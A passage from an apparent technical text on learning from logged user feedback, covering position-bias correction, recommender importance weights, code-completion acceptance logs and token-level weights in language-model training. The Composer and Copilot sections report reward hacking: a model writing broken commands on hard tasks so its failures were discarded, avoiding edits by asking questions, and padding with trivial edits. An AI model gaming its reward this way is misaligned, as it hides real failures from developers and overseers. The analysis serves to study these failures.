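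Joachims and colleagues tried this on a live search engine for scientific articles. From seven days of swaps, they estimated examination probabilities, which fell to about .12 at low ranks. They then trained two rankers on 21 days of clicks, one with weights and one without, and mixed their results in a single list to see which ranker's results people clicked on. The weighted ranker won 95 comparisons, lost 60 and tied 102. Against the hand-tuned ranker that had produced the log, it won 87, lost 48 and tied 83. Both differences are statistically significant, although the test was small.

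In the simulations, the ranker trained without weights hardly improved with more clicks, because more clicks did not reduce the bias. The weighted ranker kept improving and approached the accuracy of one trained on full relevance labels. Overestimating the small propensities did little harm, but underestimating them could hurt, which is another reason to cap weights.

The same kind of correction did not clearly help on a much larger log. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) compared several versions of it on data from the Chinese search engine Baidu's public log of 1.2 billion search sessions. The corrections reliably improved click predictions, but they did not reliably improve rankings as judged by experts on about 7,000 queries. The choice of training loss and input features affected those rankings much more.

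The corrections brought almost no benefit even though the Baidu log clearly contained position bias. One plausible explanation is that clicks and expert judgements measure different things, so an unbiased estimate of what people would click on need not match what an expert considers relevant. Baidu's own earlier comparison had also found almost no benefit, but it was weak evidence. It used position-bias figures from a software library instead of measuring them on Baidu, and a random ranking scored higher than any of the models it tested.

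### Items the system never shows

Weighting cannot correct for an item that never appears in the log. If the logging policy in YouTube's first simulation never chose item 10, corrected training would settle on item 9. If the new policy then always chose the item with the highest estimated reward, the next log would contain only item 9, and the system would never discover item 10 or detect a shift in people's tastes to item 8. Correction can therefore make the next log less informative.

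Training without importance weights creates a feedback loop, in which a video often becomes likely under the new system just because the old one recommended it. On YouTube, the correction weakened this effect, and the share of nominations from outside the control model's most-nominated videos nearly tripled. But some recommender had already shown these videos. A model can predict how people will respond to a new video from their responses to similar ones, but the prediction can't be checked until the video is shown.

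Uniformly random recommendations would do this, but from a catalogue of millions they would often be inappropriate. YouTube instead looked up the most probable videos, always kept the top few, and filled the rest of the page by sampling from the others. In the first test in the table, this didn't measurably reduce viewing time. For the second test, Chen and colleagues split users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5% and sampled recommendations only for the last group. They trained one model on data from the first two groups and another on data from the first and last. The second model's gain of 0.07% is small, but only about a twentieth of its training data came from sampled recommendations. Chen and colleagues expected a larger gain once everyone received them.

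An ordinary A/B test can miss much of the value of exploration, because if exploration in one group uncovers a good new video, the models serving the other group can learn about it from the shared log. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes an experiment on a short-video platform with billions of users. To prevent this sharing, researchers divided the videos as well as the users between the groups. Over three months, exploration gave new and rarely shown videos more exposure and increased the number that people could discover. This wider selection improved users' long-term experience.

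### Training on whole sessions

YouTube's correction uses one ratio per record and does not account for how the new policy would change later recommendations. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov et al., 2026) tested whether more ratios help. It used Yambda-5B, a public log of five billion interactions with a music service, and held out the last week for testing. A session is an unbroken run of recommended tracks. The reward is 1 for a like and 0.1 for listening to a whole track, with later rewards discounted by 10% per track.

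One network estimates the logging policy, and a copy of it becomes the new policy. Each weight is the product of the ratios for the current track and up to nine later ones, capped at 0.5. A third network predicts how a user would respond to any track, and the direct method and the doubly robust estimator use these predictions to evaluate the new policy. The table shows the estimated reward per session when one setting changes at a time.

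| Version | IPS, step by step | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method: 10 ratios, cap of .5 | 1.468 | .5395 | .6306 |
| No correction | 1.290 | .5315 | .6130 |
| 1 ratio | 1.411 | .5385 | .6250 |
| 5 ratios | 1.473 | .5390 | .6292 |
| 15 ratios | 1.454 | .5395 | .6295 |
| Cap of 1 | 1.456 | .5388 | .6295 |
| Cap of 5 | 1.270 | .5364 | .6249 |
| Cap of 10 | 1.161 | .5352 | .6306 |

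The correction raised all three estimates. Using ten ratios instead of one also helped a little, but using fifteen brought no further gain. The results for the cap were less consistent. The IPS and direct estimates fell steadily as the cap rose, while the doubly robust estimate was the same at 0.5 and 10.

A cap of .5 makes this a one-sided correction. The new policy starts as a copy of the estimated logging policy, so every ratio starts at 1 and every weight is capped at .5. These equal weights have no effect because the method divides by their sum. A record loses influence once the new policy becomes less than half as likely as the estimated logging policy to make the logged choices, but its weight can never rise above .5.

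The uncorrected model scored higher on recall, which is how often the track actually played is among the model's top 100. For tracks that preceded the highest-earning 5% of sessions or remaining parts of sessions, its recall was 26.9%, compared with 26.6% for the corrected model. Recall only counts tracks that the old system chose, so it favours models that imitate that system. Matveev and colleagues therefore treat it as a check, not the main measure of quality.

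*Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021) also found that the benefit of correction depended on the measure. Correction didn't improve the standard ranking score. On a propensity-weighted score, it helped with clicks but not with purchases, which were rarer and so gave noisier weighted averages.

The off-policy estimates in the session study also have problems. The log's reward was .5855 per session, but IPS gave 1.31 for a model trained only to predict the next track, which amounts to imitating the log. The estimated propensities are a more likely cause than weight capping, which can only lower an estimate when rewards are never negative. The imitating model had trained longer on the same task than the network that supplied the propensities, so it may have given the logged tracks higher probabilities, which would push the average weight above 1.

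The doubly robust estimator also uses those propensities, as did training, so an error in them could favour the corrected model twice. The direct method avoids this problem, but it puts the corrected model only 1.5% ahead of the uncorrected one and 0.2% ahead of a simpler model trained only on tracks that people liked or played in full. Matveev and colleagues give no confidence intervals and ran no live test, so the study is only modest evidence that the correction would improve a real service.

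### Checking estimates against live tests

Netflix made off-policy estimates of how much each row of titles on its homepage adds to viewing, and checked them against 11 A/B tests that removed rows for some users (*Beyond Raw Engagement*, 2026). Netflix used self-normalised weights, raised any propensity below .0001 to that value, and required at least 100 observations per row. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the test results. This is encouraging, but with only 11 tests, a few large effects could produce much of the agreement.

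After Meta's ranking model runs, auctions, filters and business rules also affect which advertisement someone sees, and the log doesn't record the resulting propensities. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) works around this by training a classifier to tell which policy produced a given pairing of user and advertisement. If the classifier gives a candidate policy a probability of .6 and the logging policy .2, the pairing is about three times as common under the candidate. The paper uses these ratios to weight the training of a reward model, so that the model is most accurate on the advertisements the candidate policies would show.

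On Meta's production traffic, the weighted reward model was better than an unweighted one for choosing among candidate policies. Adding a doubly robust correction made it the most accurate of the six methods at identifying the best candidate. The classifier also shows how often a candidate would choose advertisements that the log barely covers. If that would happen often, Malmir and colleagues run an A/B test on the candidate instead of relying on the estimate.

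### Recommenders that generate their choices

Some newer recommenders represent each item as a short sequence of tokens and generate a recommendation one token at a time, as language models do, so a single model can replace the separate stages. Such a model can record the exact probability of each item it generates, which YouTube's system could not do for its mix of recommenders.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model of this kind at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, where OneRec served a quarter of the traffic. The rest of the log came from the older multi-stage system, whose propensities were unavailable. The developers set the importance ratio to 1 for those records, so they did not correct for the older system's choices.

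They then ran a live test of two versions, trained on about the same number of records. One learned only from the older system's recommendations, and the other also learned from OneRec's own. Compared with the previous OneRec model, the first version lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.9% and comments by 5.0%, while the second raised them by 0.7% and 6.4%. Time in the app rose with both, by 0.17% and 0.23%, but watch time rose more with the first (1.05% against 0.65%). The model did better on most measures when it also learned from its own recommendations. The test didn't include a version with estimated propensities for the older records, so it doesn't show whether a correction like YouTube's could have produced the same results.

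Negative feedback caused a separate problem. If someone dislikes a video that the model already gives a probability of only .001, an update with a ratio of 1 pushes against that video as hard as before, although its probability can hardly fall further. OneRec's training method, Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization (GBPO), divides the current probability, π, by at least 1 − π when feedback is negative, so the ratio in this example falls to about .001. When feedback is positive, GBPO keeps the ratio at or below 1. These limits make training more stable, but the ratios no longer fully correct for the logging policy.

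In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found GBPO more stable than the other methods they tried on public datasets, with competitive accuracy. A fixed "teacher" model supplied the rewards, and a recent copy of the recommender generated the items. The experiments therefore show how to keep training stable when the data are nearly on-policy, but they don't show how to learn from an old system's log.

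Another approach is to train a generative recommender on its own outputs, with teacher models to guide it. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a 15-day live test on the homepage of 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The model trained this way raised the value of sales by 3.4% over the existing generative recommender (95% interval 0.8% to 6.1%). Rarely shown items also got more exposure and more clicks per exposure. This training needs no importance weights because the model generates its own examples, but it relies on the teachers to evaluate items that users haven't yet seen.

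## Learning from accepted and rejected code suggestions

Code editors with AI completion get feedback on nearly every suggestion they show, because the developer either presses Tab to accept it or rejects it by continuing to type. By contrast, the Google developers whom Nam and colleagues studied rated only 0.6% of their coding assistant's turns. The simplest reward for a suggestion is 1 if the developer accepts it and 0 if not.

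### What an acceptance log can answer

Suppose developers accepted 300 of the 1,000 suggestions in a log, and a team wants to add a filter that hides weak ones. When the team runs the filter over the log, it would hide 400 suggestions, including 40 that developers accepted. The remaining 600 include 260 accepted suggestions, so the acceptance rate would rise from 30% to 43%.

This estimate needs no exploration and no reward model. Any suggestion the filter shows was also shown by the old system, so the log has its outcome. A suggestion the filter hides can't be accepted. IPS would give a suggestion a weight of 1 if the filter keeps it and 0 if the filter hides it. The propensities cancel, so they don't need to have been recorded.

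Replacing a suggestion with a different one is harder to evaluate because no developer responded to the replacement, so the team needs importance weights or a reward model. The log also contains no outcomes for suggestions that an existing filter hid. To learn whether that filter is too strict, the team would have to show developers a random share of the suggestions it would otherwise hide. If that share were 5%, each suggestion shown this way would get a weight of 20.

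### Choosing between suggestions

*Counterfactual Language Model Adaptation for Suggesting Phrases* (Arnold, Chang and Kalai, 2017) used importance weights to improve phrase suggestions for people writing ordinary prose. The logging policy sampled six-word phrases one word at a time, and the log recorded each phrase's propensity. The reward was the number of words the writer accepted. The new policy could adjust a few preferences, such as how much to favour long words, and training chose the settings with the highest clipped IPS estimate.

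They capped the weights at 10, which keeps the new policy fairly close to the old one. Making each of six words 1.5 times as likely gives a weight of 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, which is already over the cap.

The log came from 74 paid workers who wrote restaurant reviews and saw almost 30,000 suggestions. On held-out reviews, the trained policy had a higher estimated reward than both the logging policy and a version that could adjust only the temperature. The trained policy favoured long words and pronouns and avoided punctuation. Arnold and colleagues didn't test it on new writers, so the gain is only an estimate. In a simulation, a policy trained this way received a higher reward than its clipped estimate.

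Training on code editor logs can sometimes do without importance weights, because the developer goes on to write the code even without accepting a suggestion. In *All You Need Is Logs*, Bibaev, Golubev and colleagues (2022) used this at JetBrains, which develops editors such as PyCharm. In these editors, a program analyser lists the names that could come next and a ranking puts them in order. If the developer picks a name from the list, or types one of the listed names in full, the log labels that name as correct and the others as wrong. A name near the bottom of the list can therefore get a positive label. The labels may still favour the old ranking somewhat, because names at the top are easier to pick.

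Bibaev and colleagues trained a ranker on these labels, using one week of logs from Python projects. The ranker put the correct name first in 87.0% of lists in the next week's logs, which came from different users, compared with 76.1% for the hand-written ranking rules. In an A/B test with 477 users, the average number of characters typed per completion fell from 2.07 to 1.83. The share of sessions in which the developer picked a name from the list rose from 24.7% to 29.2%, but the increase narrowly missed the study's significance threshold.

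The training data left out sessions in which the developer cancelled or typed something that wasn't on the list, which made up about a third of sessions in the A/B test's control group. These sessions contain no correct answer to rank higher, but they could help a model learn when not to show a list.

### Deciding when to show nothing

A suggestion costs time even when the developer rejects it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, compare the expected time with and without it. Let p be the probability of acceptance. If writing the code by hand takes equally long after a rejection as with no suggestion, showing the suggestion saves time when

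p > (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

Editing time is the time spent fixing an accepted suggestion. If checking takes 3 seconds, waiting 1, writing 20 and editing 4, the threshold is 4 / 16, or 25%. Mozannar and colleagues couldn't predict these times well from their log, so their method uses only the predicted probability of acceptance.

The log contained 168,807 GitHub Copilot suggestions from two weeks of Python programming by 535 Microsoft employees. The first of two models predicts acceptance from the code and the programmer's recent behaviour. If it is confident enough, the system makes the decision without generating a suggestion, which saves computation. Otherwise, a second model predicts acceptance using the suggestion as well.

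On held-out data, the method could hide 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. They had rejected 77.5% of all suggestions, so the method did much better than hiding suggestions at random. It would have hidden about 6% of the accepted suggestions. It would also have avoided generating 12.9% of all suggestions.

A stricter setting hid 52.9% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%. The paper estimates that this would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but says the figure is probably too high. It is too high partly because of an arithmetic error. The hidden acceptances are 4.6% of all suggestions shown, but the formula subtracts 4.6% of the *acceptances*. The correct result is about 38%. The filter would also hide a fifth of the suggestions that programmers accepted.

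Acceptance also depends on things that editor logs don't contain, such as whether the programmer is reading the suggestion or thinking about something else. In a smaller study, 21 programmers labelled what they were doing at each of 1,096 suggestions. Models predicted acceptance with 62% accuracy without these labels and 84% with them. The missing information limits how well any filter can distinguish good moments to show a suggestion from bad ones, but it doesn't bias the estimate of what a filter would have hidden.

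JetBrains built a similar filter into its editors. According to JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025), the company trained the filter with extra weight on explicit acceptances and cancellations, and less weight on an acceptance if the developer later changed the code. The company reports that the filter raised the acceptance rate by about 50% and cut explicit cancellations by about 40%, while the share of code written by completion stayed steady.

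*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports A/B tests of filters for JetBrains' cloud-based completion and of a "trigger" model that decides whether to generate a suggestion. The table shows the change in each test. An asterisk marks changes that are not statistically significant.

| Test | Users in each group | Acceptance rate | Cancel rate | Share of code from completion |
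|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | 151 and 127 | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6%* |
| Filter, Python | 111 and 94 | +32.9% | −15.5%* | −14.0%* |
| Filter, Kotlin | 95 and 62 | +47.6% | −35.0%* | −13.9%* |
| Trigger, Kotlin | 1,740 and 1,771 | +2.7% | −4.5% | −2.4% |

The filters made developers accept a larger share of the suggestions they saw, but probably reduced the share of their code that came from completion. None of the three falls in that share is statistically significant alone, but it fell in all three languages, and the much larger trigger test found a small but significant fall. Both groups in the trigger test already had a filter, which may explain why the trigger changed little else.

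The trigger test also shows why a log can't fully predict the effect of hiding suggestions. The trigger blocked about 20% of requests, but suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues explain that developers behaved differently once the trigger was running, which created more occasions for a suggestion. The two figures imply about 8% more occasions than before.

Retraining a filter is difficult because the current filter removes data needed to train the next one. De Moor and colleagues switched off the existing models to collect unbiased examples, but this made the editor so much worse to use that they could collect only a small training set for the filter. Showing a random share of the suggestions that the filter rejects would disrupt users less.

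### The bias towards short suggestions

Acceptance is a risky reward for choosing *what* to suggest because it can favour short suggestions over more useful ones. Suppose a model can write a five-line function and each line has an independent 80% chance of being right. A developer who accepts only fully correct suggestions would accept the whole function 33% of the time and the first line alone 80% of the time. A model trained to maximise its acceptance rate would therefore suggest one line, although the whole function would add about twice as many accepted lines on average (1.64 against 0.80).

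Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias with 164 Python problems. They cut each correct solution off at every possible point and used a model trained on acceptances to pick the best version. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the model picked a version that ended within the first fifth of the remaining code on over 60 problems. On at least 40, it picked only the first token. Some of this pattern may come from how Copilot selects suggestions, because the log contained only the ones it made.

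One remedy is to count the characters that developers accept and keep. GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025) reports 20% more accepted and retained characters for a new Copilot model, and a 12% higher acceptance rate. Character counts have the opposite bias, since a longer suggestion can score higher without being better. Reporting both measures makes either bias easier to notice.

### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

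Cursor, another code editor, trains its suggestion model directly on acceptances. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

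This is positive when p is above 25%, so the best policy shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Rewards of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection set the threshold at t instead. In the example at the start of this section, the filter would raise the total reward from 50 to 110, because it removes 360 rejections and only 40 acceptances.

A separate filter could apply the same threshold. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis which found that Copilot's editor used 11 features to score each situation and skipped the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues preferred to train the suggestion model itself, since it already represents the surrounding code in detail. Their actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and possible further edits elsewhere in the file.

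Cursor trains with the policy gradient, so the logged suggestions are off-policy after one update. Cursor then deploys the updated model and collects new data instead of correcting the old data with importance weights. The company says this takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step. The model changes only slightly between steps, so the weights would be close to 1 and leaving them out does little harm.

This approach depends on heavy traffic. Cursor reports over 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million in 1.5 to 2 hours. A product with a thousandth of that traffic would need two to three months to receive as many.

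Fresh data don't guarantee support either. If a few early rejections teach the model to stop showing suggestions in some situation, later logs will contain little evidence of whether that was a mistake, so the model has to keep showing some suggestions that it rates as doubtful.

Cursor says the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model mainly stopped making suggestions that developers would have rejected.

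Copilot's "next edit suggestions", which propose changes to existing code near the cursor, show a similar pattern. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's Next Edit Suggestions* (GitHub, 2025) compares each release with the version it replaced. The last column assumes that the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that developers accept.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
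|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Fewer interruptions are a real benefit, but a higher acceptance rate alone doesn't mean that developers got more useful code.

### Composer and the missing failures

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. Cursor then tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch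 of data.

Jackson and colleagues keep the data on-policy, or nearly so, because they expect old data to make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no confidence intervals, so it is hard to say how precise these small changes are.

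Fresh data didn't prevent reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward through behaviour the reward was not meant to encourage. Composer uses tools by writing commands in a fixed format, and the training pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid command. The model learned to write invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded failures didn't count against it.

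This was a selection error in the log. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an honest attempt succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. The success rate is then 60%, and with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the average reward is .20. If the model issues a broken command on every hard task, only 45% of all tasks succeed. But the pipeline discards the hard tasks, so the average reward in the remaining data rises to .80.

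| Behaviour on hard tasks | True success rate | Average reward in the filtered log |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt them | 60% | .20 |
| Write broken commands | 45% | .80 |

Importance weights can't correct this error, because the filtered log contains no broken commands to give extra weight to. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken commands as negative examples.

The other case was an error in the reward itself. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor Tab's reward of 0 for silence deliberately creates a similar incentive, but a suggestion becomes worthwhile above a known threshold. A quirk in Composer's reward meant that the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less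 often, and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users, because people trying to finish their work are harder to satisfy than a simulated test. These two cases show a limit to that argument. Users may well have been annoyed, but in one case the pipeline discarded the evidence, and in the other the reward didn't properly penalise the behaviour.

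### Copilot's model judge

GitHub Copilot's developers use one language model to grade another's suggestions during training. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams, describes a model that can complete code at the cursor, edit nearby lines and make related changes further away.

For each recorded editing situation, the model in training writes eight responses. Automatic checks reject malformed edits and edits that prevent previously compiling code from compiling. A general-purpose reasoning model then grades the rest on criteria such as correctness, necessity and fit with the developer's recent edits. An edit scoring at least 0.8 out of 1 gets a reward of 1, and a lower score gets 0. If the model in training proposes no edit where the reference answer contains one, the grading model assesses whether that was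 reasonable. Training is on-policy because the current model writes all the responses, although no user sees them.

GitHub explains why it chose this method for the earlier next edit models. It first trained a model on internal pull requests, which are finished changes submitted for review. That model tended not to edit unfinished code and often did nothing. Pull requests don't show the intermediate steps, and they contain almost no examples in which the right choice is to leave the code alone. Recordings of volunteers' editing sessions worked better, but fine-tuning on good edits couldn't explicitly teach the model what a bad edit looks like. A judge can also grade the model's output when nobody knows the correct next edit.

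This process uses developers' decisions indirectly. Microsoft ran the judge on logged suggestions and compared its verdicts with what developers had done. An AI agent then studied a sample of agreements and disagreements and revised the judge's instructions. After 24 rounds, the judge wrongly failed 8.4% fewer suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer.

The judge serves as a reward model, so training may favour suggestions it overrates. Comparing its judgements with logged decisions reveals errors on the kinds of suggestion the old models made, but it may make different errors on new kinds.

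Adding simple rules to the reward caused a more obvious problem. When Microsoft gave a bonus for responses with several edits, the models learned to add meaningless ones, such as trivial comments. The median number of edits rose from 1.33 to 1.41, while the median share of edits that the judge predicted developers would accept was 30.7%, compared with 34.4% for models trained without the bonus. The team dropped the bonus, although each group had only nine candidates and the groups also differed in other ways.

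The team also suspected that developers were accepting suggestions with promising beginnings, then rewriting them because the rest was missing. To correct for this, it added longer training examples and a second judge that rejects incomplete code, such as a function without its body. The average insertion grew from 38 to 59 characters.

### Scoring new suggestions against old outcomes

Before testing a new model on users, Microsoft runs what it calls pseudo-online evaluation. The test set contains equal numbers of situations in which developers accepted an earlier model's suggestion, rejected it, or received none. The new model makes its own suggestion. The judge sees the old suggestion and its outcome when assessing the new one.

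The old outcome is most useful when the two suggestions are similar. If the new model repeats a suggestion that the developer rejected, that rejection is good evidence against it. If the new suggestion is very different, the judge has to rely mainly on its own assessment. The resulting acceptance rate is not a forecast of the live rate, because the three kinds of situation are not equally common in real use.

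One of the measures needs no judge, because the log records which suggestions developers accepted and rejected. It is the rate at which the new model stays silent where developers rejected the old suggestion, divided by the rate where they accepted it. This ratio rose from 1.59 after fine-tuning to 2.23 at the end of the first phase of training, so the model had become better at choosing when to stay silent.

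Microsoft compared its offline scores with the results of 20 completed A/B tests. The candidates handled nearby and distant edits in the first phase, and also completion at the cursor in the second. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

| Offline score | Live outcome | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-online rejection rate | Dismissals | .38 | .62 |
| Pseudo-online acceptances per rejection | Dismissals | −.71 | −.45 |
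| Pseudo-online acceptances per rejection | Characters kept after 5 minutes | .10 | −.24 |
| Total score on replayed editing sessions | Dismissals | .84 | .60 |

The correlations between pseudo-online scores and dismissals have the expected signs in both phases, but none is statistically significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons. The 95% interval is −.95 to −.09 for the correlation of −.71, and −.92 to .34 for the correlation of −.45. Each phase had at most ten tests, so even a fairly strong relationship would be hard to confirm. The same logged situations had also been used to revise the judge's instructions, which may make the pseudo-online scores look better than they would on new data.

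The last row gives a reason for caution about offline tests in general. Models that scored higher on the replayed sessions tended to get more dismissals, possibly because that test favours models that make more suggestions. Pseudo-online evaluation looks more useful for screening out annoying models, but its scores had no consistent relation to how much code developers keep.

The final A/B tests also show how much the editor affects the feedback. When Microsoft replaced only the models, dismissals per user rose by 12.2%. When it also changed how the editor displays suggestions, dismissals were 10.1% lower than under the old system, although this result is not significant after correction for the 12 outcomes measured. One of those display changes, which stopped an ignored suggestion from reappearing in another form, cut dismissals by 22.4% on its own with the model held fixed. A log should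 therefore record the editor's version and settings, or training may penalize the model for dismissals caused by the display.

### Cost, bias and speed

None of these commercial systems corrects old logs with importance weights. JetBrains trains filters and rankers on the log, Cursor replaces old data with new, and Microsoft uses a judge.

| Approach | Main cost | Main bias | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
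| Train a filter or ranker on the log | Collecting data without the existing filter | Missing outcomes for hidden suggestions, and changes in user behaviour | Offline results at once, then an A/B test |
| Redeploy and collect fresh data | Heavy traffic, rapid deployment and exposing users to each new version | Faulty rewards, discarded records and too little exploration | 1.5 to 2 hours per step for Tab, about 5 hours for Composer |
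| Train on a judge's grades | A large number of judge calls, followed by A/B tests | The judge's errors, especially on unfamiliar suggestions | No waiting for users in training, but usually a week or more per A/B test |

Filters need the least memory and computation of the options. JetBrains' local filter takes up 2.5 megabytes and makes a prediction in one or two milliseconds on the user's own computer. But a filter can't improve the suggestions themselves, so it is most useful when a model already produces many good suggestions among the bad ones.

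Judges need much more computation. In Microsoft's first phase, they graded eight responses to each of 64 situations at every training step. The final model of that phase took 2,690 steps, or about 1.4 million graded responses, and the phase included 173 reinforcement learning runs in all. Finding a model to release was also slow, as GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 before one was good enough to replace the May release.

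Fresh data give the quickest and most direct feedback if users respond soon. Composer's users respond within an hour of an edit, but Cursor expects future models to work for several hours before anyone checks the result. Each cycle will then take longer, and more of the data will come from outdated versions of the model.

Microsoft could also use its judge as the reward model in a doubly robust estimate and use logged acceptances and rejections to correct the judge's errors. The old model would have to sample its suggestions and record their probabilities, which is most practical for suggestions of a few tokens.

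## Importance weights for whole written answers

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, so the answer's importance weight is a product with one ratio for every token:

w = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T, where r_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π₀(y_t | x, y_<t)

The importance weight for a written answer is the product, over its tokens, of π_new(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t), where π_new and π_old are the new and old models' probabilities, x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the answer's text before it. Weights for multi-turn conversations have the same form, but a single answer of ordinary length already has hundreds of factors. If the new model makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely than the old model did, the weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. If it makes each token 1% less likely, the weight is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. An answer in the first case counts about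 22,000 times as much as one in the second, although the two models' probabilities differ by only 1% at each token.

Real ratios vary from token to token. Suppose their logarithms vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a typical token becomes about 10% more or less likely. The log weight of a 500-token answer then has a variance of 500 × 0.1² = 5. If the log weights are normally distributed, the effective sample size is the number of records times e^(−variance), which is about 67 for 10,000 logged answers.

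| Answer length in tokens | Variance of the log weight | Effective sample size of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 8,187 |
| 100 | 1 | 3,679 |
| 500 | 5 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 |

An effective sample size calculated from a real log would usually look better than this. In the 500-token example, half of the average squared weight comes from the about four answers in a million that have weights above 1,800. A log of 10,000 answers will probably contain none of them, and the calculation can't show that they are missing.

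The assumption of independence has some empirical support. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured the running total of the log ratios while training a model with 4 billion parameters. The total's standard deviation grew with the square root of the number of tokens, as it would if the log ratios were independent. Arnold and colleagues could use weights for whole phrases because their suggestions were only six words long.

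### Data that is minutes old

Most methods for weighting text come from reinforcement learning of language models, where the data may be only minutes old. Some machines write answers while others use them to update the model, so an answer may come from a version several updates old. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) calls this number of updates the policy lag and the resulting change in token probabilities the policy drift. In the experiments of *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), allowing more lag slowed early training.

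Data can be off-policy even without any lag. The program that writes the answers and the program that computes the updates do their arithmetic in a different order and at different precision, so they give slightly different probabilities to the same token even with the same parameters. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learval via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the difference is small on average but can reach 1.0 in extreme cases, where one program gives a token a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0. *FlashREINFORCE* stores each token's probability when the token is generated, because recomputing it later may give a different number.

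### Which ratios to keep

One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), keeps only each token's own ratio. The old model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an advantage A, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Each token then contributes

min(r_t A, clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" holds the ratio between the two limits. Once a token in a good answer is more than 1 + ε times as likely as before, raising its probability further adds nothing, so the token drops out of the update. A token in a bad answer drops out once its ratio falls below 1 − ε.

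The table compares this weight with five others. The third column gives the weight of the last token in a 500-token answer when every ratio is 1.01.

| Method | Weight on token t | Example | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ratio, clipped (GRPO) | r_t, within 1 ± ε | 1.01 | Ignores changes in the text before and after the token |
| Whole-sequence ratio | r₁ × … × r_T | 145 | None, but the noise grows exponentially with length |
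| Length-normalised ratio (GSPO) | (r₁ × … × r_T)^(1/T) | 1.01 | Almost ignores how much likelier the whole answer has become |
| Truncated weight | min(r_t, c) or min(w, c) | 1.01 or c | Undercounts what the new model favours most |
| Cumulative-token ratio | r₁ × … × r_t | 145 | Judges a token by how the old model finished the answer |
| Selective importance sampling | 1 if a random test accepts the token, otherwise r_t | 1 or 1.01 | Moves the weights towards no correction |

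The per-token ratio is the one-step approximation that YouTube used, applied to tokens instead of videos. It works as long as the two models are close. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) weights the whole answer by the geometric mean of its token ratios, which keeps the weight near 1 at any length.

Truncation lowers any weight above the cap c to c and keeps the token in the update, whereas GRPO's clipping drops tokens beyond its limit. A related method, masking, sets any weight outside the limits to zero. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that truncation and masking sometimes only delayed the collapse of training.

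#### The cumulative-token ratio

The cumulative ratio at token t is the product of the ratios up to that token. Zhang and colleagues prove that weighting by it gives the correct gradient on average if the advantage depends only on the text so far. The whole-sequence ratio also includes the later ratios, which average 1 and add only noise.

Their experiments don't meet the condition because, like GRPO, they give every token the advantage of the whole answer, which depends on the text that follows it. The old model wrote that text, so training can penalize a good first step for the old model's later mistakes, as it did with the support assistant's clarifying question.

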